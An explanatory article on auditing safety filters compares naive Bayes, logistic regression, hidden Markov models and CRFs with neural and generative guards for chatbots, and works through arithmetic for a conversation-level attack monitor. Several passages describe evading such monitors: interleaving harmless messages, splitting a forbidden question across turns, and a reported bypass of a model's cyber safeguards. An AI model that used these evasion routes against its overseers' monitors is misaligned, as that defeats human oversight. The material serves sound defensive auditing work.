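# Inspectable probabilistic models and neural classifiers as auditable safety filters

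## Safety filters and what an audit asks of them

A safety filter is a component that scores an input, an output or an action and then allows it, blocks it or escalates it to a closer check. Mail providers use them against spam, security teams use them to detect network intruders, and AI companies put them around chatbots. Some filters are inspectable models, whose parameters have a stated meaning and are few enough, or separable enough, for a person to check. Others are neural guards, which are built from neural networks. Their individual parameters have no meaning on their own, so people judge these guards mainly by how they behave. The difference matters most to an auditor, who has to establish what a filter blocks, what it misses and how far others can rely on it.

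SpamAssassin, an open-source mail filter, is simple enough to follow by hand. It runs many tests on each message, such as checking whether the sender's address mixes letters with digits. Each matching test adds points to a total or subtracts them. By default, SpamAssassin marks a message as spam if the total reaches 5.0, and it writes the total, the threshold and the names of the matching tests into the message's header.

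A network intrusion detector monitors traffic or system logs for signs of an attack and raises alerts, usually for a human analyst. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied the alerts at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. The center had a security team of nine, and its monitoring tool raised more than 115 million alerts between 2018 and 2022.

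Neural classifiers guard Claude Fable 5, a chatbot model from the AI company Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), these smaller AI systems check requests and answers for dangerous biology. When a classifier flags a request or answer, the request goes to a model with weaker biological abilities, so a "blocked" request still gets an answer, but a worse one.

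### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

A score is the number a filter assigns to an item, and the threshold is the value at which the filter acts. The same score can justify different actions. The SpamAssassin manual calls the default threshold of 5.0 "quite aggressive" and suitable for a single user. It suggests 8.0 or 10.0 for an internet provider, and at least 15.0 for anyone who insists on deleting mail unseen.

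Two rates describe how well a filter does at a given threshold. Recall is the share of harmful items that it catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it blocks. In a small example from SpamAssassin's *FP%/FN% Percentages*, the filter misses 30 of 1,000 spam messages and blocks 2 of 1,500 harmless ones, so its recall is 97% and its false-positive rate is about 0.13%. Results on a large corpus can be much worse. In SpamAssassin's *stats-set1*, a results file in the version 4.0.2 package, recall at the default threshold is 86.1% and the false-positive rate is 2.75%, with the learning component switched off.

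Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false-positive rate, so either figure is of little use alone. The US standards institute NIST (2003) warned testers of intrusion detectors to measure both rates under the same configuration, since an operator can tune a detector to favour one or the other. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) studied filters for prompt injection, which is text meant to make a language model follow an outsider's instructions instead of its operator's. They note that a filter may usually rank harmful prompts above harmless ones and still miss many of them at the strict threshold that real use requires.

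The false-positive rate also depends on which harmless items the tester counts. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) tested a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations. The researchers set its threshold on harmless prompts that contain alarming words. The probe then flagged 59% of another harmless set, made up of prompts phrased like jailbreaks (inputs meant to make a model produce what its policy forbids). The language model itself refused only 4% of that set. Blocking harmless items because they resemble harmful ones is called over-blocking, and a single average false-positive rate can hide a lot of it.

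### Why most alarms can be false

The share of alarms that are true depends not only on recall and the false-positive rate but also on the base rate, which is the share of all traffic that is harmful. Suppose one item in 10,000 is harmful, and a filter has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%. Out of a million items, 100 are harmful and the filter catches 95. It also blocks 1% of the 999,900 harmless ones, which is 9,999. Of the 10,094 alarms, about 0.9% are true.

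With base rate *b*, recall *r* and false-positive rate *f*, Bayes' theorem gives the general form:

share of alarms that are true = (*b* × *r*) / (*b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

This share is the filter's precision. In the example, perfect recall would raise precision only to about 1%, while cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% would raise it to about 49%. As a rule of thumb, when harm is rare, the false-positive rate has to be about as small as the base rate for half the alarms to be true.

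Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) applied this arithmetic to computer security. The base-rate fallacy is ignoring the base rate when judging what a positive result means. Axelsson imagined a small installation that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records. The base rate is then 2 in 100,000. Even a detector with perfect recall needs a false-positive rate near 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be true. If recall falls to 70%, the share drops only to 58%. But if the false-positive rate rises to 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms are true, even with perfect recall. Axelsson expected a security officer to start ignoring alarms well before that point, because studies of plant operators suggested that most stop trusting a device when half its alarms are false. He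 concluded that a detector's usefulness is limited more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognise attacks.

Axelsson guessed the figure of two intrusions a day and called his probabilities subjective. His conclusion does not depend heavily on them, because any low base rate produces the same problem. Two decades later, Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found the fallacy still in effect and complained that people lack a clear idea of what a "low" false-alarm rate is.

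In the Illinois measurements, Yang and colleagues counted 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01% were connected to a successful attack. That figure is a share of alerts, so it corresponds to precision, not to a base rate. Not all the other alerts were mistakes. About 49% were benign triggers, where the rule matched exactly what its writer intended but the organisation had a legitimate reason for the activity, and at least 27% were real attacks that failed. An auditor who wants a false-positive rate therefore has to decide first what counts as harmful. The measurements come from one research network that was unusually open to outside connections, so other sites may differ.

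Base rates vary enormously between uses. Kaspersky (2026), a security company, put spam at 44.99% of the email traffic it saw in 2025. At that base rate, about 98.7% of the alarms from the filter in the worked example would be correct. Base rates can be far lower for chatbots. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, the same one in 10,000 used above. The figure was 0.07% of a week's users, so the base rate depends on whether one counts messages or users. OpenAI cautioned that its estimates could shift materially as its methods improved. Any such count also relies on a detector that makes errors of its own.

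*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail at Anthropic in which a classifier that needs little computation screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more. In one version, about a tenth of all traffic went on to the second check. With this escalation, a false positive at the first stage uses some extra computing time instead of denying a user an answer. The final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor. Even at that low rate, if one exchange in 10,000 were truly harmful, at most one flag in five could be correct.

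### The auditor's questions

Error rates describe a filter in bulk. An auditor also has to deal with single decisions, with hostile senders and with claims about inputs that nobody has tried yet:

1. Why did the filter block this item?
2. What change to the item would have changed the decision?
3. Does the score match how often such items turn out to be harmful?
4. What happens when senders adapt their inputs to get past the filter?
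5. What can anyone guarantee about decisions the filter has not yet made?

An inspectable filter makes it easy to find why a message was blocked and what change would undo the block. If a message scores 5.6 and one matching test contributed 2.0 of those points, the message would have scored 3.6 and passed without that test. An administrator who thinks the test is unfair can set its points to zero.

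The equivalent repair at Anthropic took several weeks. Staff rewrote the document used in training to specify what the biology classifier should allow, consulted experts, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. The update taught it to distinguish questions about lab results from virology research, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. A short list of rules probably couldn't make that distinction. But nobody could have predicted how the new classifier would treat a particular question by reading its parameters.

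Sometimes people cannot question a filter's decision because they don't know the filter was applied. Fortune (2026) reported on a Fable 5 safeguard against using the model for frontier AI development that took effect without notifying users. Anthropic had estimated that it would affect roughly 0.03% of traffic. The company later made the safeguard visible and apologised. Whether to tell users about a filter is a product decision, and a team could hide the workings of a readable filter too.

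A readable model can also be wrong. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) traces nine years of changes to a public collection of intrusion-detection rules in the Sigma format. When a rule raises too many false alarms, a maintainer adds an exclusion, a condition under which the rule no longer fires. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, and an estimated 86.7% were still in force after three years. An attacker with no special privileges can satisfy 64.1% of the file-path exclusions just by choosing a filename. Because the rules are in plain text, the researchers could measure the problem without running them, but being able to read the rules had not led anyone to fix it.

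A filter is calibrated if its scores match how often items turn out to be harmful, so that about 80% of the items it scores at 0.8 are harmful. Researchers often summarize the mismatch in one number, the expected calibration error. Calibration is separate from inspectability, which concerns how a filter arrives at its score, and a model nobody can read may still be calibrated. The mail filter's 5.0 is a count of points, not a probability. A neural guard's 0.8 looks like a probability, but Akinrele and Gowda point to earlier findings that neural networks tend to be overconfident. Calibration also depends on the base rate. If a score of 0.8 is accurate on a test set where half the items are harmful, the same evidence supports a probability of about 0.04% in traffic where one item in 10,000 is harmful.

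Calibration describes how a filter behaves on ordinary traffic, whereas adversarial robustness is how well it keeps its recall when senders change their inputs to evade it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how Amazon researchers bypassed the model's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and accepted that it would flag more harmless coding requests. The company also blocks a "safety margin" of probably benign requests, so that a small evasion gets only these through and not the dangerous ones. It considers full robustness probably impossible.

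Making a filter easier to inspect tends to make it less robust, because an attacker can use the same information that an honest user needs to get a decision changed. Axelsson argued that makers of commercial intrusion detectors could not keep their detection patterns secret, and that capable intruders would vary their methods to evade them. Hiding a neural guard's parameters prevents that particular leak, but an attacker can still send the guard variations of an input and see which ones pass.

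Testers measure robustness by trying attacks, whereas verification is a proof that a fixed model satisfies a stated property for every input in a stated set. People spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the systems that Cunningham and colleagues built, and none found a jailbreak that drew detailed answers to all the target questions from the final one. This is good evidence that their search failed, but a different search might succeed. A filter can therefore be accurate even when its robustness cannot be proved. Some properties of the mail filter can be proved in one line. For example, a message that matches no test with positive points cannot reach 5.0, whatever else it contains. A proof that the filter blocks all fraud would be more useful, but nobody can write down the set of all fraudulent messages for it to cover.

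Verification establishes a property of the model itself, whereas certification gives other people a checkable guarantee about the filter's decisions, along with the assumptions under which it holds. Customers may want such a certificate, and so may a company with legal duties to meet. A certificate may rest on a proof or on statistics from a test sample, but a statistical one holds only while the traffic resembles the sample. The assumptions deserve as much of the auditor's time as the guarantee. They fail most often because of distribution shift, a difference between the data a filter was trained on and the data it receives in use.

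### From readable to opaque

"Inspectable" and "neural" are the ends of a range, and naive Bayes is near the inspectable end. It stores how often each word occurs in harmful and in harmless items, and combines the evidence as if the words occurred independently within each group. A linear classifier adds up one weight per feature and compares the sum with a threshold, much as the mail filter does with points. An auditor can read through fifty named features in a morning but not half a million word weights, though they can still look up any one of them.

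Hidden Markov models (HMMs) and conditional random fields (CRFs) are structured probabilistic models, in which a probability is a product of local terms over named variables. An HMM describes a sequence in which an unseen state changes step by step and produces each observation. A person can read how likely each state is to follow another and what each one tends to produce. But if the training procedure found the states, someone still has to work out what they represent. A CRF gives the probability of a whole sequence of labels from weighted features of the input. Its labels have names from the start, but the effect of one weight depends on the neighbouring labels, so reading the weights one at a time can mislead.

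Probes are hard to place between inspectable models and neural classifiers. The basic probe in the work of Cunningham and colleagues multiplies a language model's activations by a list of weights, adds a constant and converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. This makes it a linear classifier, and anyone with access could print out every weight. But each weight applies to an activation with no stated meaning, so the printout would explain very little, and the probe belongs nearer the neural end than its formula suggests. Generative guards, which are language models that engineers fine-tune to write a verdict on what they read, are at the far neural end. A generative guard can also write out reasons for its verdict, but those reasons are more generated text. They answer the auditor's first question only if separate evidence shows that they describe what produced the decision.

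## How inspectable probabilistic models decide

Naive Bayes, logistic regression, HMMs and CRFs compute a probability from evidence with arithmetic that a person can repeat by hand, at least on a small example. Naive Bayes and logistic regression classify one item at a time. HMMs and CRFs apply the same ideas to a sequence, such as the messages in a conversation or the actions of a software agent.

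### Naive Bayes

Naive Bayes works with odds, meaning the probability that an item is harmful divided by the probability that it is harmless. It starts from the odds that the base rate implies and multiplies them by one ratio per word: the word's frequency in harmful items divided by its frequency in harmless ones. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum:

log-odds of harm = log [*p*(harmful) / *p*(harmless)] + Σₖ log [*p*(*x*ₖ | harmful) / *p*(*x*ₖ | harmless)]

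*x*ₖ is the *k*-th word of the item. Suppose a fifth of a company's incoming mail is fraudulent, so the odds of fraud are 1 to 4. The word "transfer" is eight times as frequent in fraudulent mail as in honest mail, "urgent" is twice as frequent, and "lunch" is a quarter as frequent. A message consisting of only those three words has odds of 1/4 × 8 × 2 × 1/4 = 1, or a 50% probability of fraud. In base-2 logarithms, the sum is −2 + 3 + 1 − 2 = 0. An auditor can see that "transfer" raised the score most, and that without "lunch" the odds would have been 4 to 1, or 80%.

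Training consists of counting words in labelled messages. An auditor who doubts one of the ratios can pull up the messages behind it.

The independence assumption makes the model "naive" because words in real messages often occur together. If "verify" and "account" always appear in the same messages, the model counts one piece of evidence twice, which pushes its probabilities too close to 0 or 1.

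### Logistic regression and conditional training

Logistic regression adds up evidence in the same way:

log-odds of harm = *b* + Σⱼ *w*ⱼ × *x*ⱼ

Each *x*ⱼ is the value of a feature, often 1 if a word is present and 0 if it is absent. Each *w*ⱼ is that feature's weight, and *b* is a constant that reflects the base rate. *An Introduction to Conditional Random Fields* (Sutton and McCallum, 2010) explains that, for discrete features, a naive Bayes classifier can be converted into a logistic regression with the same decision boundary, and vice versa. The two differ in how training sets the weights and the constant.

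Naive Bayes is a generative model, trained to fit the joint probability *p*(*y*, *x*) of a label *y* and a message *x*, so it models what fraudulent and honest messages look like. Logistic regression uses conditional training, which fits only *p*(*y* | *x*), the probability of the label given the message. Training chooses the weights that maximize the probability of the correct labels in the training data, without modeling how probable the messages themselves are.

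Suppose "verify" and "account" are each four times as frequent in fraudulent mail as in legitimate mail and always occur together. When they appear, naive Bayes multiplies the odds of fraud by 16. Conditional training adjusts the weights so that the predictions fit the labels better, which gives the two words a combined weight of 2 in base-2 logarithms, or a factor of 4. According to course notes from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, the two methods produce identical classifiers if the independence assumption is true and the data are unlimited.

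Training data for new kinds of attack is usually limited. Ng and Jordan (2001), in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, found that logistic regression has lower error with enough training data, but that naive Bayes may approach its own, higher error limit with far fewer examples. A team with forty examples of a new scam might therefore do better with naive Bayes at first. Sutton and McCallum caution that nobody can predict which classifier will have lower error on a particular data set.

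Conditional training makes the weights harder to interpret. A naive Bayes ratio describes one word and would stay the same if the modeller dropped every other word, whereas a logistic weight describes what a word adds given all the other features. In the example, weights of 1 and 1 give exactly the same predictions as 2 and 0, or as 7 and −5. An auditor who found 7 and −5 would conclude that "account" is a sign of honesty. Modellers usually add a penalty on large weights, which rules out 7 and −5 and spreads the weight over both words, but each word then looks half as important as it would be on its own.

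Named features still help a lot in finding out what a classifier relies on. In *PsychoPass*, Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) tried to predict jailbreak attacks from the path a conversation takes through a space of text representations. Simple classifiers performed almost perfectly, but the researchers traced most of this performance to one feature, the number of turns. When they removed it, a smaller but consistent signal remained. A filter that kept the feature might treat long conversations as attacks.

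### Hidden Markov models

Ozmen and Majumdar object that current guardrails check one turn at a time while attacks unfold over a conversation. Agents that use software tools have the same problem. *ChainWatch* (Narayan, Jyoti and Singh, 2026) gives the example of an attacker who gets a banking agent to check a balance, list the payees, add a new payee and transfer money. Each call is permitted on its own, so the fraud is visible only in the sequence.

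An HMM can follow such a sequence through its unseen state. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, specify the model by three sets of numbers: the probability of starting in each state, the probability of moving from each state to each other one (the transition table), and the probability of each observation in each state (the emission table). The probability of a sequence of states *y* together with a sequence of observations *x* is a product of entries from these tables:

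*p*(*y*, *x*) = Πₜ *p*(*y*ₜ | *y*ₜ₋₁) × *p*(*x*ₜ | *y*ₜ)

For the first step, *p*(*y*₁ | *y*₀) stands for the starting probability. The formula assumes that the next state depends only on the current one and that each observation depends only on the state at that moment. If the state could never change, the HMM would reduce to naive Bayes with messages in place of words.

Take a monitor that watches a conversation and assumes that the user is either benign or carrying out an attack. It starts with a probability of 0.95 for benign and 0.05 for attack. These are its transitions:

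| Current state | Next: benign | Next: attack |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Attack | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The monitor sees each message as one of three symbols:

| State | Ordinary | Probing | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Attack | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Another component has to sort the messages into these symbols. If that component is a neural classifier, an auditor can read how the monitor combines the classifier's verdicts but not how the classifier reaches them.

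The forward algorithm computes how probable an attack is after each message. For each state *j* it keeps a running number αₜ(*j*), the probability of having seen the messages so far and being in state *j* now. To update it, the algorithm adds up all the ways of getting into state *j* and multiplies by the probability of the new observation:

αₜ(*j*) = [Σᵢ αₜ₋₁(*i*) × *p*(*j* | *i*)] × *p*(*x*ₜ | *j*)

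Suppose a user sends an ordinary message, then a probing one, then a forbidden one. After the ordinary message, the number for benign is 0.95 × 0.85 = 0.8075 and the number for attack is 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015. Attack's share of the total is 0.015 / 0.8225, or about 0.018.

At the probing message, the user may have just switched to an attack (0.8075 × 0.1 = 0.08075) or may have been attacking already (0.015 × 0.8 = 0.012). Multiplying the sum, 0.09275, by 0.4, the probability of a probing message during an attack, gives 0.0371. The same steps for the benign state give (0.8075 × 0.9 + 0.015 × 0.2) × 0.13 = 0.0949. Processing the forbidden message takes one more round of the same arithmetic.

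| Message | Number for benign | Number for attack | Probability of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.8075 | 0.0150 | 0.018 |
| Probing | 0.0949 | 0.0371 | 0.281 |
| Forbidden | 0.0019 | 0.0118 | 0.864 |

The result is exact because it accounts for all eight ways the user could have moved between benign and attack over three messages. Listing every path soon becomes impractical, since *N* states and *T* observations give *N*ᵀ paths, or about 10¹⁵ for two states and 50 messages. The forward algorithm keeps one running total for all the paths into each state, so the number of steps it needs is proportional to *N*² × *T*, which is 200 in this case. A variant called the Viterbi algorithm finds the most probable path by keeping only the largest term at each step instead of the sum. In the three-message example, that path is benign, attack, attack, which holds 57% of the total probability.

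Inference can be exact with this little computation because the variables form a chain, and an auditor can reproduce the filter's output in a spreadsheet. Sutton and McCallum point out that exact inference is intractable for general graphs, where any variable may depend on any other, so modellers have to approximate.

### What an auditor can read in the tables

Each message changes the odds of an attack by a factor that comes directly from the emission table. A forbidden message is 15 times as probable under attack as under benign (0.3 / 0.02), so it multiplies the odds by 15. A probing message multiplies them by about 3.1, and an ordinary one by about 0.35.

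The transition table also raises the estimated probability of an attack. The estimate was 0.018 after the first message, and it rises to 0.113 before the monitor processes the second, because the table gives a benign user a one-in-ten chance of turning hostile at each step.

An auditor can also change a message and rerun the calculation. Making the second message ordinary lowers the final probability from 0.864 to 0.692, and making the third ordinary instead lowers it to 0.130. With a blocking threshold of 0.8, either change would have let the conversation continue. The same three messages in reverse order give 0.324, because the forbidden message comes first and its effect has partly faded by the end. A naive Bayes model with the same starting and emission probabilities would give 0.462 in either order.

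An auditor can also find mistakes in the tables that no single conversation would show. In the long run, this transition table puts users in the attack state a third of the time, since 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.2) = 1/3. The attack probability for someone who sends only ordinary messages therefore rises from 1.8% to about 5% and stays there. To match a base rate of one in 10,000, the entry for turning hostile would have to be about 0.00002 instead of 0.1. With that entry and a matching starting probability, the attack probability after the same ordinary, probing and forbidden messages would be about 0.2% instead of 86%. Most of the monitor's apparent confidence comes from an assumption about how common attackers are, and an auditor can find the number that sets this assumption and ask who chose it.

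The tables also show that the monitor's probability falls quickly after the forbidden message. One ordinary message lowers it from 0.864 to 0.457, a second to 0.203 and a third to 0.101. An attacker could send three pleasantries to bring the probability back down, then try again. To counter this, an operator could lower the 0.2 in the transition table or keep a conversation under review once it has crossed the threshold.

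Rules built on top of the model can be inspected in the same way. *Risk Assessment and Security Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a defence that uses an HMM to track the state of a dialogue and blocks the dialogue when a risk score stays at or above 0.6 for three consecutive rounds. If each round is scored separately, an attacker can avoid triggering the rule by making every third message harmless.

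ChainWatch names its hidden states after the stages of an attack: reconnaissance, trust building, injection, escalation, lateral movement (spreading to other servers or agents) and exfiltration (sending data out). Five rules watch the sequence of stages. Two of them raise a critical alert and block the pending call, while the other three only warn a human. In a scenario about a hijacked WhatsApp server, Narayan and colleagues mention only the rule for sudden jumps between stages, and they describe it as raising a critical alert. Under their own specification that rule only warns, so the victim's messages would be redirected while someone read the warning. A reader can find this error from the written rules, even though ChainWatch is still a design. Narayan and colleagues chose the general shape of the transitions, such as making forward steps more probable than backward ones, but left the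 actual values to be estimated from labelled data that does not yet exist. The stages are easy to read, but there is no evidence so far that the monitor would catch attacks.

### Conditional random fields

An HMM needs a probability for each observation in each state. These probabilities are easy to specify for three symbols, but a designer may also want the model to use features such as whether a message contains encoded text, repeats a request that the chatbot has refused, or arrived two seconds after the last one. These features overlap, so the HMM must either model how they occur together or incorrectly treat them as independent.

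In 2001 Lafferty, McCallum and Pereira, in *Conditional Random Fields*, proposed to train the sequence model conditionally instead. Their model stands to the HMM as logistic regression stands to naive Bayes. For a chain of labels, the formula is:

*p*(*y* | *x*) = (1 / *Z*(*x*)) × Πₜ exp[Σₖ θₖ × *f*ₖ(*y*ₜ, *y*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ)]

Each *f*ₖ is a feature that can depend on the current label, the previous label and any part of the input. For example, a feature might equal 1 when the label is "attack" and the message contains encoded text, and 0 otherwise. Its weight θₖ sets how strongly the feature counts for or against a sequence of labels. *Z*(*x*) is the sum of the same product over all possible label sequences, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

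The conversation monitor is easy to rewrite in this form. Each entry in its tables becomes a feature whose weight is the entry's natural logarithm, so a step from benign to attack has a weight of −2.30 and a forbidden message under attack has −1.20. This CRF gives the same 0.864 for the third message. A designer can then add the feature for encoded text without modeling how common encoded text is. The forward algorithm now computes *Z*(*x*), with the same amount of computation as before.

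Lafferty and colleagues compared the models on part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word as one of 45 types such as noun or verb. With the same features, the HMM got 5.69% of words wrong and the CRF 5.55%, though the CRF was slightly worse on words missing from the training data. When they gave the CRF a few spelling features, such as whether a word has a capital letter or ends in "-ing", its error fell to 4.27% overall and from 48% to 24% on unseen words. Almost all the benefit came from the features that conditional training made it possible to add. A filter that has to handle new slang and deliberate misspellings may benefit in a similar way, though tagging newspaper text is much easier than catching people who are trying to evade detection.

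The single *Z*(*x*) for the whole sequence solves a problem in an earlier conditional model, the maximum entropy Markov model (MEMM). An MEMM uses a separate classifier at each state to choose the next one, and the probabilities of the steps out of each state must add up to 1. If only one step leads out, it gets probability 1 whatever the evidence. Lafferty and colleagues call this label bias. On artificial data designed to provoke it, the MEMM had an error of 42% and the CRF 4.6%. A safety monitor with label bias could not lower the probability of a path that had entered a suspicious stage with one exit at the next step, even if the next message was harmless.

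The drawback of this solution for an auditor is that CRF weights are not probabilities. Adding 5 to every transition weight would change no prediction, because *Z*(*x*) would grow by the same factor as the score of each label sequence. Only differences between weights matter, and a change in the weights at one state can offset a change at another. So an auditor who wants to know what a feature does should change it in a real example and recompute the output, which is exact and takes little compute, instead of relying on the size of its weight.

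CRF training is easy to reproduce. Sutton and McCallum show that a CRF has exactly one best set of weights when the training data contains all the labels and the modeller penalises large weights. Two people who train a CRF to completion with the same data, features and penalty should therefore get the same model.

### Where readability ends

The monitor's tables were easy to interpret because its states had meanings. If people have labelled each message as benign or attack, training an HMM consists of counting, and each state has the meaning the labellers gave it. Without labels, modellers generally use the Baum-Welch algorithm, which starts from guessed tables, estimates how often the model was in each state, recalculates the tables from those estimates and repeats. The resulting states make the data probable but may not match any category a person would recognise.

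Part-of-speech tagging is a good test of this, because linguists already know the categories that the states should match. *Controlling Complexity in Part-of-Speech Induction* (2014) reports that the hidden classes of standard HMMs do not align well with real parts of speech. *Second-Order Belief Hidden Markov Models* (2015) offers a reason: this kind of training tends to give every state a similar number of words, whereas real categories differ enormously in size. That is discouraging for safety filters, because harmful traffic is so much rarer than harmless traffic. A two-state HMM trained on unlabelled conversations would probably split them by common topics, such as coding and small talk, long before it found the one in 10,000 that is an attack.

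A little human work can improve these models a lot. In *Does Baum-Welch Re-estimation Help Taggers?*, models that learned from hand-labelled text generally did better than those that relied on re-estimation, even when the labelled text came from a different source. Jurafsky and Martin note that starting conditions are very important in practice, and that speech recognition engineers often set the HMM's structure by hand.

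Some systems use unnamed states. *PoLLMgraph* (2024) fits an HMM to a language model's internal activity to detect hallucinations, and its hidden states are clusters learned through Baum-Welch training. An auditor could print the transition table, but learning that state 7 usually follows state 3 would not help much. Naming the states in advance only partly helps. The monitoring framework *CENTRY* (2026) divides its hidden state into parts for the risks from an AI system's data, hardware and model. Someone still has to test whether the "hardware" part tracks hardware problems rather than something else that changes at the same time.

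Language also breaks the independence assumptions. *Tagging the Teleman Corpus* describes the assumption that a word's category depends only on the few before it as plainly untrue but a successful approximation. The approximation may work less well against an attacker. "Yes, go on" is harmless after a recipe and harmful after half the instructions for a weapon, but the emission table has only one entry for it in each state. If someone splits a forbidden question into four messages that each look ordinary, the monitor's attack probability never gets above about 5%. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) found that HMMs used for a related task, estimating the risk of a running system, can severely underestimate that risk. An auditor could verify every number in such a model and still miss the problem, because the error is in the model's structure.

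Finally, larger models are harder to check. The conversation monitor has only 12 numbers. A tagger with 45 tags and a vocabulary of 50,000 words has more than two million emission probabilities, and an HMM with 4,000 states, the scale that researchers use to steer text generation, has 16 million transitions. ChainWatch has only six states, but it describes each tool call by 20 numbers, so each state needs a probability distribution over 20 dimensions, which is far harder to check than a row with three entries. Running a large model still takes little computation compared with listing every path, but the amount grows with *N*² and becomes significant when there are many states. Training also slows down. Sutton and McCallum trained a CRF with three labels in 16 minutes and one with 45 labels in almost four days, though the second also had about four times as much text.

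The CRFs in Sutton and McCallum's examples have between about 190,000 and 510,000 parameters, and they cite one with 3.8 million features, which is far too many for anyone to read. Modellers can shrink such a model with a penalty that sets most weights to zero. In the best cases Sutton and McCallum know of, about 1% of the features were enough for comparable accuracy, but 1% of 3.8 million is still 38,000. McCallum (2012), in *Efficiently Inducing Features of Conditional Random Fields*, instead adds combinations of features only when they significantly improve the fit, and reports better accuracy with far fewer parameters. The resulting model has fewer weights, but the conditions under which they apply are more complicated. One weight might apply only when a message contains encoded text, follows a refusal and mentions a file. An auditor can still look up every weight that affected a particular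 decision, but it is much harder to be sure that none of the others will cause trouble later.

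## How neural guards decide

People choose the features for a logistic regression or a CRF, while a neural guard learns its own from examples. The guard often then applies plain logistic regression to those learned features to make its decision. Learning the features accounts for most of the guard's accuracy, but also for most of the difficulty in auditing it.

Nearly all current guards are transformers, the type of neural network behind chatbots. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), gives each token a vector (a list of numbers), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes information from other tokens into each token's vector, in proportions that the network computes from the vectors. After a dozen layers, "shoot" has different vectors in "shoot the wedding in black and white" and "shoot the guard at the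 gate". The vectors inside the network are called its activations.

### Encoders with a final layer

An encoder is a transformer that turns text into vectors and writes nothing. Engineers take one that has already learned from a large amount of ordinary text, add a final layer and fine-tune the network, meaning that they continue its training on labelled harmful and harmless examples. The finished guard condenses its input into one vector *h* and computes:

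*p*(harmful) = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*))

The sigmoid function σ converts log-odds into a probability, so this is logistic regression with *h* in place of named features. Many guards instead have two outputs, one for harmful and one for safe, and apply a softmax, which divides the exponential of each output by the sum of both exponentials. The resulting probability of harm equals the sigmoid of the harmful output minus the safe output. For example, outputs of 2.0 for harmful and 0.5 for safe give σ(1.5), or about 0.82.

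*COGNIT-Guard* (Chen, 2026) describes an encoder of this kind with 322 million parameters. It reads only the user's prompt, before the chatbot does, and takes about 22 milliseconds on a Huawei accelerator chip. It needs no access to the chatbot's internals, so it can screen prompts for any chatbot, including one that another company hosts.

Reading a whole conversation takes more computation, because attention compares every token with every other. A conversation of 24 turns with 256 tokens each has 6,144 tokens, or about 38 million pairs per layer. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that encodes each turn separately, which reduces this to about 1.6 million pairs. A small second transformer then processes the 24 summaries and can also attend to individual tokens. The guard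 keeps only the most recent 24 turns and cuts each one off at 256 tokens. An auditor can therefore establish that it cannot detect anything outside those limits without having to interpret its weights.

### Generative guards and the label-token score

A generative guard is a language model that answers a question about the text. In Google's *ShieldGemma* (2024), the question includes the user's message, the wording of one safety policy and, when the guard is checking a response, the chatbot's answer. It asks whether the content violates the policy, and the reply has to start with "Yes" or "No". Before a language model writes a token, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The guard's score compares two of them:

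score = *p*(Yes) / (*p*(Yes) + *p*(No))

If a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.30, "No" 0.10 and other tokens the remaining 0.60, the score is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10) = 0.75. ShieldGemma's full formula also has two adjustable settings. A temperature *T* raises each probability to the power 1/*T*, and a constant α pulls the score towards 0.5. With *T* = 2 and α = 0, the same example scores 0.63. Changing either setting can move a score across a threshold of 0.7, but not across 0.5.

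Other guards compute the score differently. *Granite Guardian* (2024) adds up the probabilities of variants such as "Yes" and "yes" before comparing the two labels. *TWGuard* (2026) uses only the probability of the first token, which it takes as the score if the token is "unsafe" and subtracts from one if the token is "safe". The methods agree when the two labels hold nearly all the probability, as they should in a well-trained guard. When the labels hold much less, TWGuard's rule can score a "safe" verdict as riskier than an "unsafe" one. For example, an "unsafe" verdict with a probability of 0.30 scores 0.30, while a "safe" verdict with the same probability scores 0.70. An auditor who receives scores should therefore also ask for the formula.

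The score also depends on the question. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) applies the two-token formula to general models that read images and text, and examines how much the score shifts with the prompt.

The main attraction of generative guards is that some accept a policy written by the operator, without retraining. According to *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026), OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, NVIDIA's Nemotron-3.5-Safety and Shieldstral all do this. Other open guards available in late 2026 include Meta's Llama Guard 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and YuFeng-XGuard. The smallest Qwen3Guard has 0.6 billion parameters, while the smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard has 20 billion. Chen puts the usual delay for generative guards with 7 billion parameters or more at roughly 200 to 600 milliseconds.

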